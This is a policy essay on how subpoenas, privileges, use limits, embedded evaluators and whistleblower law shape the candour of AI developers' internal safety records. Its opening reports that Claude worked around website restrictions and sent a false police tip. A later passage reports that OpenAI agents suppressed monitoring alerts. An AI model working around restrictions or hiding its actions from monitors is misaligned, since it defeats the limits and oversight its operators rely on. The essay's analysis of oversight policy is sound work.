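On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

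Anthropic published this report after watching several states pursue OpenAI, which is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that developers stop publishing bad news once one of them gets into legal trouble. Outside pressure probably played some part in the decision, though. European regulators had also asked Anthropic about incidents of this kind, and the owner of an affected website could have complained publicly. Silence might then have looked worse than disclosure, as in the unravelling argument.

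The disclosure was also slow in at least one case. In July a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and other coverage. Even if the public sees a report published in October as candid, it can come too late for the people affected.

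According to Korbak and colleagues, Altman publicly committed OpenAI on 12 September to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Korbak and colleagues feared that the company would use their dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or limit what auditors could see. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing, according to Mills (2026) in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*.

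The announcement suggests that OpenAI has not abandoned outside scrutiny, but monitoring a test gives outsiders less access than working like an employee. An employee can read colleagues' messages, sit in on meetings and ask why someone changed a severity rating. Evaluators who could do the same would learn much more about how openly staff discuss risk.

Giving evaluators that kind of access creates legal risks. An opposing party could subpoena their notes, and showing them a lawyer's advice could waive privilege, because no selective-waiver statute covers disclosures to evaluators as one does for disclosures to bank examiners.

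### Why nobody can yet measure the effect

The public evidence consists mostly of developers' publications, records obtained by litigants and statements by former employees. A chilling effect would appear in what current staff write to each other, which outsiders can't see. A developer could publish more reports while its engineers discussed their doubts by phone instead of in writing.

Even someone with access to OpenAI's files could not isolate the subpoenas' effect just by comparing records from before and after, because too much else changed at about the same time.

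| Change at OpenAI | How it could affect the records |
|---|---|
| States demanded in August that it preserve evidence | More old messages survive, even if staff write no more than before |
| It created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions | Staff log more incidents |
| It paused training of its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October | Fewer incidents occur |
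| News of the dismissals broke on 1 October | Staff share less with outsiders, and perhaps write less |

All of these events except the new framework and the preservation demand happened within about a week of California's subpoena. If engineers wrote fewer warnings in October, the subpoena or the dismissals might have been the cause.

A better study would compare teams within the company. The subpoenas mainly concern model testing, so a chilling effect should be stronger among the people who run tests than among, for example, IT staff. The dismissals would still complicate the comparison, because safety staff probably took them more personally than other staff did.

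The study would also need a count of incidents that does not depend on staff reporting them, which monitoring software could provide. Suppose the software flags 200 worrying actions by agents in August and 200 similar ones in November, and staff write up 120 of the first group and 118 of the second. Although the number of reports hardly changed, staff may have become less candid if half of the August reports named a probable cause and only a fifth of the November ones did. Researchers would then have to rule out that the later incidents were harder to explain.

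OpenAI found in October that agents could suppress alerts, which is also a problem for this method. If agents hide more of their actions, the software will flag fewer incidents, and engineers could appear to report a larger share of incidents.

Researchers would need the text of the reports as well as their number, and data on how often staff copied lawyers, used disappearing messages or arranged a call instead of replying. They would also have to check a sample of severity ratings by repeating the tests. OpenAI's embedded evaluators might be able to collect this information if the company let them. OpenAI would have reason to hesitate, because a finding that its engineers had stopped writing down their concerns would be valuable evidence for the states suing it.

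## Which rules could keep both access and candour?

Legislators will probably have to decide how to treat AI developers' internal risk records before anyone can measure how current disclosure demands have affected those records. They can choose from five main designs, and a law could combine several.

| Design | Closest existing model | What a regulator gets | What an opposing party in court gets |
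|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep specified records | Aviation software standards; the EU's Code of Practice | The records | The records, through discovery |
| Confidential reports with use limits | US cyber-incident reporting law of 2022 | Reports, for limited purposes | The company's other records, but not the report |
| Protected analysis, compelled facts | US patient safety law of 2005 | The facts, and the analysis if the company shares it | The facts |
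| Access through people | Bank examiners; whistleblower laws | Staff's answers and the results of its own tests | Testimony and the company's records |
| Reports with liability protection | Leniency for environmental audits | Test results, incidents and near misses | Depends on how far the protection reaches |

### A duty to keep specified records

A law could require developers to record specific details of each safety test, such as the model version, what the testers tried, how long they took to get past each safeguard, how serious they thought the result was, whether anyone advised against release, and who responded to that advice. A developer without this record would face a fine or an adverse inference in court.

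*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points to an existing aviation standard, DO-178C, which requires detailed documentation throughout the life of an aircraft's software so that authorities can audit it. The paper also argues that NIST's guidance on AI risk should require developers to record each trade-off they make and their reasons for it.

US federal courts have a rule on missing electronic evidence, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, but it covers much less. It applies only if:

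1. a party lost electronic information that it should have preserved for a lawsuit it faced or expected;
2. it lost the information because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it; and
3. nobody can restore the information or replace it through further discovery.

If the loss harmed the other side's case, the judge may order whatever is necessary to repair that harm, such as letting the other side tell the jury about the loss. The tougher penalties are an adverse inference, dismissal of the case or judgment against the party that lost the information. The judge may impose these only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information, so even gross carelessness isn't enough.

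Google's deleted chats led to an adverse inference because Judge Donato found that the company had intentionally failed to preserve them. But this rule on lost evidence would not have helped anyone suing General Motors over notes that its staff never took, because there were no notes to preserve. It would also not cover a developer whose chats disappeared after a day, before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit.

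A statute could close this gap by requiring developers to create the record and allowing the inference if it is missing for any reason. Judges already do something similar under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, which can let an injured person rely on the accident itself as evidence of negligence when the defendant is better placed to explain it. To be fair to developers that lose a record by mistake, the statute could let them rebut the inference, for example by repeating the test on the same version of the model.

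The main danger is that developers would complete every required section but reveal very little. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. In the earlier worked example, too, the company responded to a fine for having no report by writing a bland one.

The law could reduce this danger by requiring details that an inspector can check. For example, if a developer must record how long its testers took to get past a safeguard, an inspector can repeat the test. A developer that wrote "40 hours" when its testers had taken four would then have to explain the false entry. A vague entry such as "further work on monitoring may be worthwhile" can't be proved false. Requiring details works much less well for opinions, since no test can show whether a researcher wanted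 to delay a launch.

### Confidential reports with limits on their use

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is the most developed American model of a use limit. It requires companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health care to report serious cyberattacks to the Department of Homeland Security within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. A report must describe the affected systems, the weaknesses the attackers exploited and the defences in place.

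In return, the company keeps any privilege over what it reports, much as banks do when they share documents with examiners, and the public cannot obtain the report through a records request. Regulators generally may not penalise a company based on information they obtained solely from its report. Nobody may use the report, or any draft the company made solely to prepare it, in court. Agencies may still use reports to respond to specific threats of death or serious harm, so a use limit need not stop a regulator from dealing with an emergency.

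Schwarcz and colleagues consider the protections too narrow, because plaintiffs in other lawsuits could still discover the information a company had shared. They seem to understate how well the act protects the report itself, but they are right about the rest of the company's files, because records made for any purpose other than preparing it remain open to discovery. If an engineer messaged her manager on the night of an attack and the company later quoted her in its report, a plaintiff could still get the message, though not the report.

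They also object that laws like CIRCIA protect the sharing of information without encouraging anyone to produce it. A company that avoids investigating an attack will have little to report. Defenders of the act could reply that it at least stops a report from adding to the company's legal risk, and that a separate rule could require companies to investigate and keep records.

Companies also need to trust that the protections will last. An earlier law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that voluntarily share technical signs of an attack, provided they remove personal information and meet other conditions. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it temporarily in November. Information shared before the lapse remained protected, but companies could not be sure that information shared during the lapse would be. CIRCIA's mandatory reporting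 depends on a final rule, which the government failed to issue by its October 2025 deadline, so there has been little time to see whether CIRCIA's protections make reports more candid.

### Protecting the analysis but not the facts

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege that would start when a cyberattack occurs, rather than when a lawyer gets involved. It would cover what a company's technical staff and outside investigators wrote while responding to the attack. The company could share this material with regulators, insurers and auditors without losing the privilege, so it would have no legal reason to refuse them a report. Engineers could run the investigation, and lawyers would no longer need to control who spoke to whom.

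The privilege would not cover anything created before the attack. Two earlier proposals, by the law professor Jeff Kosseff and the Sedona Conference, would also have protected a company's routine security work. Schwarcz and colleagues rejected that broader protection because they found little sign in their interviews that fear of disclosure was distorting routine work. They also worried that companies would hire consultants to run ordinary security scans just to hide the results.

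One proposal is to add a rule of evidence modelled on Federal Rule 407, which bars an injured person from using repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. A company could then introduce stronger login checks after a breach without giving its opponents an argument that it should have had them all along.

In exchange, companies would have to disclose more facts. The simplest version would extend CIRCIA's reporting duties to all severe cyberattacks, but the company would still decide what evidence to collect. A more ambitious version would automatically preserve server logs, copies of disks and other forensic evidence, separately from the company's investigation, and give plaintiffs access to it in discovery.

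A law could require developers to preserve AI agents' logs for anyone harmed, while protecting what engineers later write to each other about why the safeguards failed. This could suit agents well because software can record nearly everything they do, as METR found after the Hugging Face attack.

The privilege would do less to encourage candour in red-teaming before a release. The researcher who wanted to hold the launch wrote her message before anyone was harmed, so a plaintiff could still use it to prove what the company knew. That helps the plaintiff but gives the researcher no new reason to write candidly. Legislators would also have to define "incident" carefully, because if every failed test counted as one, a developer could bring most of its red-team reports under the privilege.

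A harder problem is that facts may mean little without the analysis. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng) compares two disputes over TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence in criminal trials. In 2015 a California court refused to let a defendant's experts see the source code, partly because patents and published articles already described the method. In 2021 a New Jersey court allowed access after hearing that a similar program's code contained a design choice that exaggerated the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have found that choice by reading that program's documentation.

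Even a plaintiff who receives all the logs may lack the experts and computing power to interpret them. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest requiring tools that analyse the evidence as well as store it, and mention one that generates reports on hacked email accounts. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For instance, a developer that does not want to hand over its model might run the plaintiff's tests on its own computers.

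### Access through people

A regulator that can question staff and test models depends less on what a company writes down. Three members of Congress released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The rival FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations for testing. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

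Celeste Maloy, the draft's one Republican sponsor, described the plan as bringing in "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The closest parallel is the team of examiners that works all year at a large bank. Those examiners can also read the bank's emails and minutes, but a right to test an AI model does not by itself include a right to read its developers' messages or attend their launch meetings. Unless the final law grants those rights, evaluators could discover that a safeguard was weak without learning that staff had already warned about it.

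A narrower bill would authorize federal evaluators to request developers' internal measurements of how far AI is automating their research, including estimates of the work completed without human review (Office of Rep. Whitesides). Such a request would produce useful numbers and methods but reveal little about who disagreed with whom.

Staff will speak freely to an evaluator only if they trust whoever receives the findings. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An engineer might tell a technical regulator about a weak safeguard but keep quiet if she thought a politician could use the information to reward or punish her employer. Legislators could partly address this by specifying who receives the findings and forbidding evaluators to pass on employees' names.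 Evaluators can also miss problems, as the inspectors based at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant did for years.

Whistleblowers can reveal what evaluators miss, but ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that these laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that one of the 13, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

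California's SB 53 now protects some reports of serious danger even if no one has broken the law, but late amendments narrowed the group of employees it covers (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection, and outsiders cannot easily check.

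A whistleblower who can point to a dated warning and the reply to it is far more persuasive than one who must rely on memory. Whistleblower protections therefore work best alongside a duty to keep records.

### Liability protection for developers that report

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting system specifically for AI. Developers would give governments their test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and records of incidents and near misses. They would share information about risks and safeguards with each other and with independent experts, but only governments would learn how developers had built their models. To discourage free-riding, a developer would receive other developers' reports only if it contributed its own.

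One paper, some of whose authors worked at Google DeepMind, acknowledged that a legal duty to disclose test results might discourage some developers from testing rigorously. It proposes a safe harbour, a rule protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in disclosure, combined with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. It also suggests that auditors could help detect misreporting.

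The effect of protecting developers from "liability arising from taking part" depends on what the phrase covers. If it covers only lawsuits over the act of sending a report, developers still have to worry about what the report reveals. If it covers lawsuits over any problem a developer has reported, a company could report a dangerous flaw, leave it in place and escape liability for the harm.

Kolt and colleagues cite environmental law as a possible model, but companies used leniency under that law mostly to admit paperwork violations. The evidence on environmental audits is mixed, but it favours protecting the audit report over forgiving the conduct it describes.

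Later work has put more emphasis on protecting the people who find problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. An evaluator who can publish a flaw without fear of a lawsuit gives the public information that does not depend on the developer's candour.

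### Who pays for the candour

A use limit may encourage an engineer to write a frank warning, but it also stops people harmed by the model from using that warning to win compensation. Claimants already face serious obstacles. Cen and colleagues found that courts often dismiss AI cases, or the parties settle them, before anyone examines the main dispute. A claimant may also need some inside information to justify a request for more.

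The version of the earlier example in which a regulator reads every report in confidence helps show when a use limit is worth imposing. The company pays an extra $2 million if a plaintiff obtains the candid report, compared with an extra $200,000 for the bland one.

| Chance that a plaintiff obtains the report | What the company writes without a use limit | Expected compensation that the limit removes | What the company writes with the limit |
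|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Candid report | $100,000 | Candid report |
| 15% | Bland report | $30,000 | Candid report |

At 5%, the use limit costs injured people $100,000 and gains nothing, because the company would have written candidly anyway. At 15%, it costs them only $30,000 and leads the company to write a candid report instead of a bland one, which may prevent some injuries. Use limits are therefore easiest to justify where fear of lawsuits has already suppressed candid writing, as it seems to have done in investigations after cyberattacks.

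The table leaves out deterrence. One reason for a company to act on a warning is that a jury may read it later. With a complete use limit, a company that ignored its researcher's message would pay no more than a company that never received one. The regulator would then have to pressure companies to act, and it could do so only if the limit still let it order repairs or penalise companies for failing to make them.

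Legislators could reduce the conflict between access and candour with an exception for substantial need, like the one for work product. But an engineer cannot know in advance whether a judge will apply the exception to her message, so the protection would reassure her less.

Another approach is to make compensation depend less on what the company knew. The SAFE AI Act draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. If that liability did not require proof of fault, the owner of a hacked website would need to prove only what the developer's agent had done. The agent's logs might be enough to prove that, so protecting the engineers' messages from disclosure would do little to weaken the owner's claim for compensation. Protecting them would still make punitive damages harder to win, since those usually depend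 on what the defendant knew.

In the nuclear power version of this arrangement, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for a radiation accident at the insurance available to it. The cap is meant to ensure that victims get paid quickly. But as Kierans and colleagues note, capping liability does not limit the harm, and victims of a large enough disaster could receive much less than they lost.

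Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes draft House legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. If such a law still required plaintiffs to prove what the company knew, candid records would be more useful to them, and the company would have more reason not to create those records.

### Whether careful developers need the protection

Kierans and colleagues argue that a careful developer has less to fear from its own documents than lawyers assume. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if the whole industry did less. In a well-known 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not fitting a working radio receiver, although most tugboats lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Courts could similarly measure an AI developer against a voluntary standard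 such as NIST's, and a developer that had followed the standard would need records to prove it.

They also cite research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough records of how a company governs its risks could significantly reduce its liability and help it get insurance and finance. This is expert opinion about what would persuade a court, not data on actual cases. Viscusi's mock jurors, by contrast, usually awarded higher damages when the company had analysed the risk.

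Both results may be right, because the effect depends on what the developer does after a warning. Suppose a written warning saves the developer $500,000 in a later lawsuit if it acted on the warning, and costs it an extra $2 million if it didn't. On average, its written warnings will then help it in court only if it acts on more than 80% of them. A developer that usually fixes what its testers find would therefore need no special protection. If a legislature granted a use limit to everyone, the limit would most help developers that often ignore their testers' findings.

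However, careful companies ignore some warnings for good reasons, since many turn out to be wrong or trivial. A jury that knows about the accident may not accept those reasons. Recording the reply as well as the warning would help, which is a good reason to include the reply in the minimum contents of any required record.

### The researcher's message under three rules

The table shows what would happen to the hypothetical researcher's warning to her six colleagues under three of the designs. The second column assumes a stronger use limit than CIRCIA's, one that protects internal messages as well as reports.

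| | Duty to keep specified records | Use limit covering internal messages | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the message? | Colleagues, the regulator and opposing parties in court | Colleagues and the regulator | Colleagues, opposing parties in court, and evaluators if the law lets them read messages |
| What can they use it for? | Repairs, penalties and evidence in a lawsuit | Repairs and orders to make them | Repairs, new tests and evidence in a lawsuit |
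| Does she have reason to write it? | Yes for the test results, less for her advice | Yes | Some, but she could tell an evaluator instead |

The duty to keep records requires her to report that two people got past the safeguards in an afternoon, and the company risks a penalty if she doesn't. Her advice to delay the launch is less well protected. She may leave it out if the required form has no space for it. If there is a space, her manager may encourage her to write "no objection", so the form would need to go to someone else.

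The strong use limit gives her the most freedom. The regulator could read her message and order the developer to fix the monitoring, but somebody later harmed by the model could not show the message to a jury. She would gain much less under CIRCIA's actual terms. She wrote the message to her colleagues and not solely to prepare a report, so it would still be open to discovery.

She could explain the problem in person to an on-site evaluator, who could try to bypass the safeguards that afternoon. The regulator might learn more this way than from any document. But if she told the evaluator instead of writing to her six colleagues, the company would have no record of the warning.
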